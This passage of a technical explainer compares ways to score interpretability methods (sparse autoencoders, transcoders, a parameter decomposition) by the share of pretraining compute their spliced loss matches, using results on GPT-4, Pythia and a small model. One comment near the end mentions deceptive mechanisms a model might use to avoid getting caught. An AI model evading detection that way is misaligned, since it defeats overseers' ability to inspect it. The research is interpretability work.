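| 1.0 | 0.14 | 50% | 0.04% |

The three curves roughly agree at losses between those of the two measured models, but they differ by a factor of three far above the weaker model's loss. A share is therefore fairly reliable when the spliced loss falls between the losses of real models, and much less reliable when it comes from extending a formula. Reporting a range, along with both losses and the constants, would let readers judge how reliable the share is.

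The choice of curve, like the choice of baseline, does not affect rankings within one model but does affect comparisons between papers. Two equally good explanations may get a share of 20% from one curve and 10% from another.

### A family of smaller models

The most direct way to get a curve of loss against compute is to train a series of smaller models with the same data, tokenizer and recipe as the original, then measure each one's loss on the text used for the splicing test. If one of them matches the spliced loss, dividing its training compute by the original's gives the share, without a formula for the curve.

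EleutherAI trained all the Pythia models on the same number of tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size, N. Michaud and colleagues measured the trend loss ∝ N^(−0.083) for these models. On that trend, a model with a loss of 2.1 nats would need 56% of the compute of a model with a loss of 2.0, and a model with a loss of 3 would need 0.8%. The trend has no irreducible term. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that adding one substantially improved the fit for autoencoders' own reconstruction error. A language-model trend without one may also fit the strongest models poorly, and the largest Pythia model did depart from the trend.

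The family must also divide its compute sensibly between parameters and tokens. If every model sees the same number of tokens, the small ones have far more data per parameter than the large ones, and some models will use their compute less efficiently than a model of a different size would. Such a family instead shows how large a model has to be to reach the spliced loss on the same data. Lucius Bushnaq suggested reporting that size as an alternative to compute. *The Journey Matters* (2025), a study of networks trained with many weights removed, uses a similar measure. It finds the smallest ordinary model that matches a sparse model's loss, with compute and data held constant, and divides that model's size by the sparse model's final size.

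Many networks have no suitable smaller models in their own family. GPT-2 small, which much of the work on circuits and autoencoders uses, is the smallest GPT-2 that OpenAI released. Comparing it with small models from another family has the same problems as borrowing a published scaling law.

### A published scaling law

A scaling law needs no new training, only the constants that other researchers have fitted. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

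L(N, D) = L∞ + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

where L∞ is about 1.69 and A and B are constants. This law has two exponents, one for parameters and one for tokens, and neither is the b of the conversion formula. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so extra compute has to pay for growth in both. When a developer divides the compute in the best way, the two terms shrink in step, and the exponent for compute follows from

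1/b = 1/0.34 + 1/0.28

which makes b about 0.15. A researcher who used the token exponent, 0.28, as b would report 36% in the first example, where the correct figure for well-divided compute is about 15%.

The law also depends on the text and tokenizer it was fitted to. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) compares its models with Chinchilla and warns that the law doesn't transfer directly, because the data and tokenizer differ. As a rough correction for vocabulary size, it multiplies the loss by ln 32,000 / ln 50,000, or 0.959. In the first example, this lowers the losses from 2.0 and 2.1 to 1.92 and 2.01, and the share from 38% to 30%. The correction is crude because it assumes that loss is proportional to the loss of uniform guessing, but it shows that a 4% change in both losses matters.

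Differences in text can matter more. Gemma-7B had a loss of 2.54 nats on the test text of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and their residual-stream autoencoder at layer 20 raised it by 0.24. If L∞ is 1.7 and b is 0.3, the share of pretraining compute is 43%. But they found that this text differed from Gemma's pretraining data, so more of the 2.54 may be irreducible for any model trained as Gemma was. If L∞ were 2.3, the share would be 10%. With b = 0.15, the two shares would be 19% and 1%.

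### The network's own training curve

A third option uses only the network's own training run. Developers usually record the loss during training, and the model's size doesn't change, so compute is proportional to the number of tokens seen. The share is the percentage of the training run completed when the network first reached the spliced loss. Bushnaq and colleagues define the measure this way for their small language model. The data and tokenizer match exactly, and the method takes almost no extra work if the developer saved the losses or enough intermediate copies of the model (checkpoints).

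The problem is that a checkpoint is an unfinished model. Most developers lower the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights, towards the end of a run. Many use cosine decay, which lowers it gradually along a curve that ends at a planned final step. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that the planned end point therefore affects every step, and that a checkpoint halfway through such a run is not equivalent to a model from a run of another length. If the run had been planned to be half as long, the learning rate would already have been lowered by that point.

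In experiments with models of up to 210 million parameters, *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that training and validation loss both dropped suddenly when the learning rate decayed. Checkpoints from before the decay therefore have a higher loss than a separate run with proper decay could have reached with the same compute. For example, if a network passes a loss of 2.3 at 30% of its training, a separate run with proper decay might have reached 2.3 with 20% of the compute. An explanation with a loss of 2.3 would then score 30% on the training curve instead of 20%.

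In the same paper, a constant learning rate followed by a short cooldown, of less than 20% of the steps, reached the same final loss as cosine decay. In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 was nearly enough to match it. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping one long run at a constant rate, branching off a short cooldown at several points, and using the final loss of each branch as a point on the curve. This requires planning in advance or enough compute to continue training from old checkpoints.

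Model size introduces a second error, which can make the share of compute too low or too high. A network trained on far more text than its size can use is close to the best loss a model of that size can reach, and that floor replaces L∞ on its own curve. Suppose the floor is 1.9 nats and larger models could reach 1.7. With b = 0.3, a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 leaves 10% of the compute on the network's own curve, compared with 38% on a curve that levels off at 1.7. The 67-million-parameter model of Bushnaq and colleagues trained on about 52 billion tokens, or nearly 800 per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla researchers recommended roughly 20. Its own curve may therefore give a smaller share for the same rise in loss than a curve of well-proportioned models would. If a network is too large for its training text, its own curve gives a share that is too high, because a smaller model could have reached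 the spliced loss with less compute than the partly trained large one.

Bushnaq and colleagues accordingly warn that comparing shares between two networks assumes that both used their compute about equally well.

### The autoencoder on GPT-4

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports the best-known figure, for an autoencoder with 16 million latents. When its reconstructions replace GPT-4's activations, the loss matches that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder recovers 98.2% of the loss when the baseline is zeroed activations. OpenAI trained it on residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the network.

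Both numbers can be right because the two scales divide the same rise in loss by different things. Loss recovered divides it by the damage from zeroing the residual stream, which is enormous. The share depends on the reducible loss, which is small in a strong model. Writing s for the share, the formulas combine to

1 − loss recovered = (R / D) × (s^(−b) − 1)

where R is the original network's reducible loss and D is the rise in loss from zeroing the activations. The ratio R / D is the same for every autoencoder at that point in GPT-4, so the published pair of 98.2% and 10% fixes it for any chosen b. It is then possible to estimate the scores that other shares would correspond to, without knowing GPT-4's loss or the baseline.

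| Compute-equivalent share | Loss recovered, b = 0.3 | Loss recovered, b = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 99.94% | 99.93% |

By this estimate, GPT-4 with an autoencoder that recovered 95% of the loss would have the same loss as a model trained with about 1% of GPT-4's compute. Going from 10% to 90% of GPT-4's compute would require recovering less than two more percentage points of the loss. The choice of b hardly affects the result within the range shown.

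The 10% is harder to check, because the paper reports it in one sentence without giving the two losses or the curve. The paper also trains autoencoders on a series of models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, so OpenAI did have suitable models for measuring such a curve. The paper used 64-token contexts in all its experiments, and models predict less well with so little text, so a curve measured on longer contexts would be wrong for this test.

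### Bushnaq's estimate for other autoencoders

Lucius Bushnaq later argued in an online post that the GPT-4 result was probably among the best for autoencoders. He estimated that splicing one of the strongest available autoencoders into a language model's residual stream usually reduces the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He guessed that most autoencoders preserve performance equivalent to between 1% and 10% of the original compute, or less, and said he would be quite surprised if any had reached 50% on a model that wasn't tiny. These figures are for one autoencoder at one layer, and he expected that they might be lower still when studying circuits, which requires several autoencoders at once.

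He extrapolated the estimates from Chinchilla curves, assuming compute-optimal training, so they have the same problems as other estimates from borrowed scaling laws. He also found most papers hard to convert, because they report loss recovered but not the original or baseline loss. His figures are best read as an informed guess about the order of magnitude. The Gemma calculation above gives anything from 1% to 43% for one autoencoder, which is too wide a range to confirm the guess or rule it out.

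The argument behind the estimate resembles Greenblatt's and doesn't depend on the exact curve. An explanation that misses most of a model's features might still raise the loss by only a fraction of a nat. Bushnaq thought KL divergence had the same defect. Destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might change its predictions only moderately, because the remaining 5% could handle the most common cases, while the same destruction in GPT-2 would be obvious. An equal KL divergence would then mean that GPT-4 had lost much more structure than GPT-2.

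### Shares published since 2025

Few papers have adopted the measure. Bushnaq and colleagues reported shares for their parameter decomposition in 2026 and knew of only one earlier method with a published share, the GPT-4 autoencoder. At least one other paper, *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), had reported a share, by comparing spliced versions of Pythia-160M with the model's own checkpoints.

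A transcoder with 32 active entries was trained to imitate the MLP in the model's sixth layer. It also had a direct linear path from input to output, which improved the imitation. Replacing this one MLP with the transcoder raised the model's loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. Replacing the residual stream at the same layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss to about that of a checkpoint trained on 10% of the data.

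They then replaced part of the transcoder with explanations in English. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each of the 32,768 entries, and a second model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, used the description and the text to predict how strongly the entry would respond. They rescaled the predictions to match the distribution of the true activations. The resulting loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data, which is about the same as the loss from setting the MLP's output to zero. Without the rescaling, the loss was equivalent to that of a barely trained model.

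Most of the damage came from inactive entries that Llama marked as active. Even if it classified 99% of the inactive entries correctly, it would mark over 300 as active by mistake, ten times as many as should be active. In practice, it classified about 80% of them correctly.

| Network | What the explanation replaces | Curve | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Residual stream at one layer, with an autoencoder | Not given with the figure | 10% |
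| Pythia-160M | One MLP, with a transcoder | Own checkpoints | 25% |
| Pythia-160M | Residual stream at one layer, with an autoencoder | Own checkpoints | About 10% |
| Pythia-160M | One MLP, with a transcoder run from English descriptions | Own checkpoints | 10–15% |
| 67-million-parameter model | All weight matrices except the embeddings | Own training curve | 8–27%, depending on the subcomponents left on |

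The Pythia figures are rough. Paulo and Belrose tested only the last token of each of 10,000 pieces of text for the transcoder, and 1,000 for the autoencoder. The original model's loss was 3.19 ± 0.09 nats, and loss did not fall steadily across successive checkpoints on this sample, so more than one checkpoint may match a given spliced loss. Averaging over many more tokens would fix this. That would take little compute for the autoencoder and the transcoder, but much more for the English descriptions, which already required 327 million separate predictions.

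### Fine-tuning the model around the autoencoder

Researchers usually try to lower the spliced loss by building a better autoencoder. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the autoencoder fixed and adjusted the language model. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction AB that is added to it, where A and B are narrow matrices with few parameters. They trained the corrections to minimize the KL divergence between the spliced model's predictions and the original model's.

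On Google's Gemma 2 models, with 15 million tokens of training, the corrections closed 30–55% of the gap between the spliced and the original loss, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The paper gives these gaps in nats, not as shares of compute. If the original loss were 2.0 nats and the curve had L∞ = 1.7 and b = 0.3, a gap of 0.01 nats would correspond to 90% of the original model's pretraining compute and a gap of 0.17 nats to 22%. Halving a gap of 0.1 nats would raise the share from 38% to 60%.

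The gains were larger when several autoencoders ran at once. The table gives the loss of Llama-3.1-8B with autoencoders spliced in at evenly spaced layers.

| Autoencoders | Loss before adaptation | Loss after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

With 15 autoencoders and no adaptation, the model does little better than guessing uniformly over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 11.8. The conversion to compute breaks down at such losses, since a network passes through them in its first few hundred steps of training. Errors compound across layers here, as Bushnaq expected, and adaptation removes much of the compounding.

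A lower loss after adaptation doesn't mean that the autoencoder explains more, since its dictionary hasn't changed. The corrections may have made the later layers better at handling its errors or supplying what it leaves out, which was Greenblatt's worry about retraining the rest of a model around an explanation. The share then describes the adapted network together with the autoencoder, and a separate test is needed to tell whether findings about that combination hold for the original network.

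Fine-tuning also lowered the loss of a sparse replacement for all of GPT-2 small. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) first rewrote the model with few active weights, which gave a loss of 3.90, and then trained those weights further until the loss reached 3.44. The process used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.884 billion needed to train a sparse model from scratch to a loss of 3.45. This percentage compares two ways of making a sparse model, so it is not a compute-equivalent share, which would compare the compute an ordinary model needs to reach 3.44 with the compute used to train GPT-2 small.

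### Objections to the measure

Conmy objected that a compute share requires data on smaller language models, while loss recovered requires only the network and the autoencoder. Gao replied that smaller models take little compute to train compared with the large one and that many model series already include them. Gao's reply holds for a developer, since training models with a tenth and a hundredth of the large model's compute adds only 11% to the total. Conmy's objection is stronger for an academic group that studies somebody else's model and can't repeat its training.

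Nanda liked the idea but thought getting the scaling laws precise enough was a pain. In a later reply to Bushnaq, he repeated that finding the right curve is hard and said that he usually reported the change in cross-entropy loss. The calculations above support his objection when the scaling law is borrowed or the spliced loss is far outside the measured range. The objection is weaker when the spliced loss falls between the losses of models in a family, or between those of properly cooled-down checkpoints.

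Conmy also doubted that shares could be compared between different points in a network, because splicing an autoencoder into an attention layer raises the loss a little, into an MLP layer more, and into the residual stream most. Gao answered that any measure of reconstruction has this problem, since different parts of a network hold information of different importance. Conmy then conceded that one could rescale the share for each point.

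The Pythia results show why the share of compute would need rescaling, and that rescaling again requires choosing a baseline. Removing the sixth-layer MLP leaves the model with the equivalent of about 10–15% of its pretraining compute, so an explanation with a share of 10–15% has explained nothing. The transcoder's 25% closes 12–17% of the distance from there to 100%. On a logarithmic scale, it closes 27–40% of the distance, because removing the MLP reduces the equivalent compute by a factor of 7 to 10 and using the transcoder reduces it by a factor of 4. The same spliced loss therefore gives a share of 25% but rescaled scores ranging from 12% to 40%.

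Nanda also objected that researchers should judge autoencoders by how much they help with practical tasks. He guessed that they could be useful tools despite the large drop in equivalent compute, though he agreed that the drop was real, easy to overlook and bad. An autoencoder that finds the direction for refusal, for example, can help someone control refusals even if splicing it in ruins the model's predictions elsewhere. The share of compute retained matters when somebody claims that the autoencoder's dictionary accounts for what the model does.

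### A perfect share without an explanation

A full copy of the network gets a share of 100%, just as it does with loss recovered, and Bushnaq pointed out that the network's own neurons already provide such a copy. Requiring sparsity helps but is not enough. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that an infinitely large dictionary with a separate entry for each possible activation could reconstruct every activation perfectly using a single active entry. Despite its sparsity, such a dictionary would have no structure to learn from.

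Training can also inflate the share. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily get almost perfect reconstruction with only the important subcomponents switched on if they trained for it directly. The share on that test would then be close to 100%, but the decomposition wouldn't capture more of the model's computation. They therefore leave this test out of the training objective and instead train for accurate reconstruction when unimportant subcomponents are also switched on, chosen either at random or to make the reconstruction worse.

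One reply to Bushnaq's post proposed judging autoencoders on two axes, the compute share and how well people can explain the entries. An explanation would have to state necessary and sufficient conditions for an entry to become active. Progress would mean improving on one axis without getting worse on the other. Rewriting the Pythia transcoder in English comes close to measuring both at once, because it runs the explanations themselves, and the result shows that performance on the two axes is still far apart.

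### Equal loss and equal abilities

Conmy argued in reply to Greenblatt that a spliced GPT-4 with a share of 10% may have different abilities from a model trained with a tenth of the compute, even though the two have the same average loss. An early checkpoint has seen only part of the training text, while the spliced network keeps its fully trained weights outside the part the explanation replaces.

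Only tests of the spliced model can show how far the two differ. Bushnaq urged researchers who splice an explanation into a model to spend some time talking to the resulting model and work out how it is worse. Another participant suggested looking for drops in particular subjects on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Chen and colleagues ran the spliced Gemma model on MMLU and two other benchmarks, and report that their adaptation improved its overall performance. Comparing such results, subject by subject, with those of an ordinary model with the same loss would show whether the share is a fair summary of what the spliced model can still do.

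## One decomposition scored against every reference point

Few papers include enough numbers for a reader to score one explanation on several scales, but Bushnaq and colleagues' May 2026 paper on their parameter decomposition does. It reports the loss under six kinds of masks, the share of pretraining compute that each loss corresponds to, and the damage from ablations chosen to be as harmful as possible.

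### Splitting and masking the weights

Their language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. About 39 million of these make up the embedding matrix, which the decomposition leaves alone. The other 28 million belong to 24 weight matrices, and the method rewrites each matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each product UVᵀ, called a subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix. It outputs the direction U, scaled by how much of the direction V the incoming activation contains. Δ is the small remainder. The researchers allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 were in use after training.

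The second network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each token. An importance of 0 means that one can switch the subcomponent off, fully or partly, without changing the output. An importance of 1 means that it has to stay on. On average, 205 subcomponents per token have an importance above 0, or 2.1% of those in use. To test the decomposition, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask

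m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.2, the mask can lie anywhere from 0.2 to 1, and if g is 0 it can take any value from 0 to 1. Drawing each r at random gives stochastic masks. Searching for the values of r that do the most damage gives adversarial masks.

Training uses both kinds of mask and penalises high importances, with an extra penalty for subcomponents that matter on many tokens.

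Working on parameters still involves a choice of baseline activation, because a mask of 0 sets the subcomponent's output to zero, although Bushnaq and colleagues say the approach avoids that choice. The difference from ordinary zero ablation is that training favours subcomponents whose output can be set to zero, or to any value between zero and normal, with little harm.

### Loss and share of pretraining compute

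The table gives the loss on held-out text. All the masked versions leave out the remainder Δ.

| Masks | Loss | Rise | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | – | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| On if importance is above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| On if importance is above 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% |
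| On if importance is above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

The version with everything on is nearly the original model, yet it loses almost a fifth of the compute because the share is calculated from the model's own training curve, which was almost flat by the end. The last 17,600 of the 100,000 training steps, about 9 billion tokens, lowered the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Early in training, 3,800 steps lowered it from 3.02 to 2.94. A difference of 0.01 nats therefore changes the share by 17.6 percentage points at the top of the table, but by only half a point between 2.94 and 2.95.

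Rounding matters a great deal at the top of the scale. A loss reported as 2.71 could be anything from 2.705 to 2.715, and 2.72 anything from 2.715 to 2.725, so the true gap lies between 0 and 0.02 nats. Even at a gap of 0.02, each thousandth of a nat would correspond to nearly a percentage point of compute. Ordinary noise in the measured training curve could move the 82.4% by several points but would barely change the 8.0%.

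Another curve would give quite different shares. On the trend that Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models, losses of 2.72, 2.84 and 3.02 correspond to 96%, 57% and 27% of the compute of a model with a loss of 2.71. The Pythia models were also trained on the Pile, but the test text differs. The small model's own curve gives lower shares, as expected for a model that saw far more text than its size could use.

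### The same losses on other scales

A uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens has a loss of 10.83 nats. Against that baseline, the highest loss in the table scores

(10.83 − 3.02) / (10.83 − 2.71) = 96%

Bushnaq and colleagues do not give a bigram loss, so a comparison has to use the bigram entropy that Belrose and colleagues measured on the Pile. Assuming 4 bytes per token, that entropy is 5.66 nats. This is an estimate, because the small model trained on only part of the Pile.

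They report a fourth reference point in a different unit. Setting all weight matrices to zero gives a KL divergence of 67.2 from the original model. If the original model's probabilities matched the true token frequencies, the loss would rise by the same amount, to about 70 nats.

| Masks | Loss | Zeroed weights (estimate) | Uniform guess | Bigram (estimate) | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
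| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 82.4% |
| Stochastic | 2.84 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 95.6% | 26.9% |
| On if importance is above 0 | 2.94 | 99.7% | 97.2% | 92.2% | 11.8% |
| On if importance is above 0.5 | 3.02 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 89.5% | 8.0% |

The masks rank in the same order in every column. All four versions look practically perfect in the zeroed-weights column, where their scores span half a percentage point, but they differ by up to a factor of ten in the last column. The bigram column is the least certain of the four columns. Assuming 3.5 bytes per token instead of 4 would lower its last row from 89.5% to 86%.

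### Ablations chosen to do the most damage

It is easy to build a decomposition that has a low loss with its unimportant subcomponents switched off but doesn't explain how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate component for each input, built to reproduce the model's output on that input and marked as the only important one there. Switching off the other components leaves the output unchanged, so this decomposition scores 100% on every scale above. But it is only a lookup table, which one could build without looking inside the model.

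Adversarial masks expose the lookup table. If the other components are unimportant on an input, leaving any combination of them on should not change the prediction. In the lookup table, leaving some of them on ruins it by adding outputs meant for other inputs. The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations of different inputs, since the subcomponents that matter on one input should not disturb the result on another.

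The search for the worst masks starts from some initial r values and calculates how the KL divergence would change if each one moved slightly. It then moves each value in the direction that increases the divergence, keeps it between 0 and 1, and repeats.

Bushnaq and colleagues restrict the search by giving each subcomponent one value of r for a whole batch of 128 passages of 512 tokens. Otherwise, the search could exploit noise. Suppose 10,000 unused subcomponents each add a tiny error of +1 or −1 unit to the output. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 100. A search tuned to a single token could switch off all the negative ones, raising the total to about 5,000 even though nothing is wrong with the decomposition. When all 65,536 tokens share one setting, the search can cause a large error only by finding a fault that recurs across many of them.

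KL divergence is not symmetric, so scoring the results requires knowing its direction. Bushnaq and colleagues put the original model's predictions, p, first, as in the formula given earlier for sparse autoencoders. A uniform guess then has a divergence of ln V − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of p. This divergence is at most ln V, or 10.83 nats, but it would have no upper limit in the other direction.

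The figure of 67 for zeroed weights fits the stated direction. The reverse direction would require the original model to give the zeroed model's top-ranked tokens typical probabilities of 10⁻²⁹ or less, which is implausible. The stated direction can explain the figure because the model uses the same embedding matrix to read tokens and to score possible next tokens. With every other matrix at zero, the current token's vector goes straight to the output, and the token that best matches it is probably the current token itself. The zeroed model therefore confidently predicts that each token will repeat, which is nearly always wrong.

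If the original model's entropy is close to its loss of 2.71, a uniform guess diverges from it by about 8.1 nats and the bigram model by about 2.9. These figures are approximate because the rise in loss and the KL divergence don't exactly match in this model. The divergence was 0.24 with random masks on random subsets of the matrices, while the loss rose by only 0.13 with random masks on all of them.

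| Search steps | KL divergence | Score against zeroed weights | Score against uniform guess (estimate) | Score against bigram (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 98.8% | 90% | 72% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 98.0% | 83% | 54% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 94.3% | 53% | −30% |
| 160 | 25.3 | 62.4% | −211% | −757% |
| 320 | 40.2 | 40.2% | −396% | −1,265% |

After 160 steps, the masked model scores 62% against zeroed weights, even though it is much worse than a model that ignores its input. That last comparison doesn't depend on the estimates, because the masked model's divergence of 25.3 is more than twice the largest a uniform guess could have. By 80 steps, the masked model is probably worse than a table of word pairs, but it still scores 94% against zeroed weights.

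The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, so none of these rows shows the true worst case. A score under adversarial ablation means little without the number of steps. Wang and colleagues' completeness result similarly depended on whether they sampled subsets at random or searched for bad ones.

Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition is somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all to 160. They don't think complete robustness is desirable and have no settled view of how much is enough, but they suspect that much more is achievable. They suggest asking which ablations someone would actually want to perform. For example, if a researcher removes the subcomponents that matter for biology, the model should behave as before on other text, and a long search is unlikely to find that particular set of masks. This standard is reasonable for editing a model, but meeting it is weaker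 evidence that the decomposition describes how the model computes.

### Six subcomponents that beat the model

The same problem affects small circuits. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched twice for the fewest subcomponents needed to keep this prediction. In one search they switched off all the others, and in the other they also required the prediction to survive random and adversarial masks.

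| Masks on the rest of the model | Circuit of 6 | Circuit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The circuit of six does 153% as well as the full model, measured by the probability it gives to the right word. It works in a sensible way, with one path carrying "female" forward from "princess" and another predicting a pronoun after "lost". But it leaves out whatever suppresses rival predictions, so the prediction collapses when the rest of the model is partly on in an unfavourable combination. Even the circuit of 150 is incomplete, since adversarial masks lower its score below the original 0.586.

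A second example compares the masks with the full model. On the text "< u , v", the original model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing a particular group of attention subcomponents in the second layer from the full model lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same group from the circuit lowers it to 0.021 if the other masks are adversarial, but leaves it at about 1.000 if the others are off. Of the two circuit tests, only the adversarial one shows that the group matters. Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects much of the published work on circuits, because most of it tests circuits without an adversary. Their evidence is a handful of prompts in one small model.

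### Comparison with GPT-4's autoencoder

Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8–27% with the 10% for the autoencoder on GPT-4. They consider their result favourable because they replaced the whole model, while the autoencoder replaced the activations at one layer. Their caveat about how well each model used its training compute also applies to this comparison.

The top of their range is not a fair comparison with the autoencoder, because an autoencoder passes on only its active entries, whereas stochastic masks leave nearly all the unimportant subcomponents running at half strength on average. The versions that use only the important subcomponents have shares of 8–12%, about the same as the autoencoder's. Matching the autoencoder while replacing 24 matrices is still a good result, but errors have much less room to build up in a four-layer model than in GPT-4.

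The scores also don't account for the size of the network that chooses the masks. Based on the published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also processes each passage in both directions, so the masks on one token can depend on later tokens that the language model doesn't have access to. It is trained to match the original model's predictions, not to predict the correct next token, so training doesn't encourage it to pass information about later tokens through the masks. But the rounded-mask losses still depend on this network as well as on the subcomponents.

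### Comparison with transcoders

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the same model's four MLP layers and replaced all four layers with them at once. They tested ordinary transcoders, which each imitate one layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose entries can also write to later layers. When trained the usual way, to imitate each layer's output, both kinds raised the loss more than the decomposition did at the same sparsity. This held for three ways of counting sparsity, which matters because an active subcomponent is not equivalent to an active transcoder entry.

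The decomposition had an advantage in that test because its training rewards matching the model's final predictions. When the researchers trained the transcoders for the same goal, the decomposition no longer did better in every comparison. The results then depended on whether each transcoder read the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The researchers can also replace one layer at a time. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, for ordinary transcoders and for the decomposition.

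| Trained with | Tested the same way | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier errors included | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with original activations |
| Original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with earlier errors included |
| One layer replaced at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four replaced |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

A rise of 2.9 nats takes the model's loss to about 5.6, roughly the estimated loss of a bigram table. The transcoders had learned to correct for the errors that occurred in training, much as a model retrained around an autoencoder can learn to make up for what the autoencoder omits. The best transcoders beat the decomposition in the setting used for training, which Bushnaq and colleagues regard as an expected trade-off for faithfulness. A single loss score from that setting would have reversed the ranking.

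These numbers are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Replacing only the MLP layers raised the decomposition's loss by at least 0.32, but masking all 24 matrices by the same rule, which keeps everything with an importance above 0 switched on, raised it by 0.23. The two experiments must differ in more than the parts replaced, so it is safer to compare methods within each experiment.

The methods also differ in stability. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the decomposition from several random starts and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained to imitate each layer reached 0.81, but those trained on final predictions reached only 0.44. The decomposition can therefore reach its scores with noticeably different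 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

However, their method does not keep producing narrower parts when given more subcomponents. They varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, and the number in use hardly changed. By contrast, when they enlarged the transcoders' dictionaries from about 4,000 entries to about 32,000, 57% of the entries in the small dictionary had more than one close match in the large one.

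### Responses since publication

An early commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement objected that the method looks for parts that matter on few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding may be used much more often. The commenter's example was the mechanisms a deceptive character uses to avoid getting caught, which might be rare in ordinary text but common after further training. The reply was that the method had already found a mechanism for looking back at the previous token that is active almost everywhere. The method would have trouble, however, separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were active on every token. The scores above don't test this, because they come from a small model and ordinary text.

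Two later experiments built on the decomposition without retesting its loss or divergence figures. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* uses the same model and subcomponents to study what further training changes. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, kept the decomposition method fixed and compared ways of grouping subcomponents into larger mechanisms. He had predicted that a measure based on the gradients of the output would recover known mechanisms best, but grouping subcomponents that are important at the same time did better.

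In the October 2026 version of their paper, Bushnaq and colleagues still describe the model as small and the decomposition as less robust to adversarial masks than they would like. They attribute part of this weakness to the search for those masks, which is fairly primitive. A better search would probably find more damaging masks for the existing decomposition, and so lower its scores, before it helped to train a more robust one.
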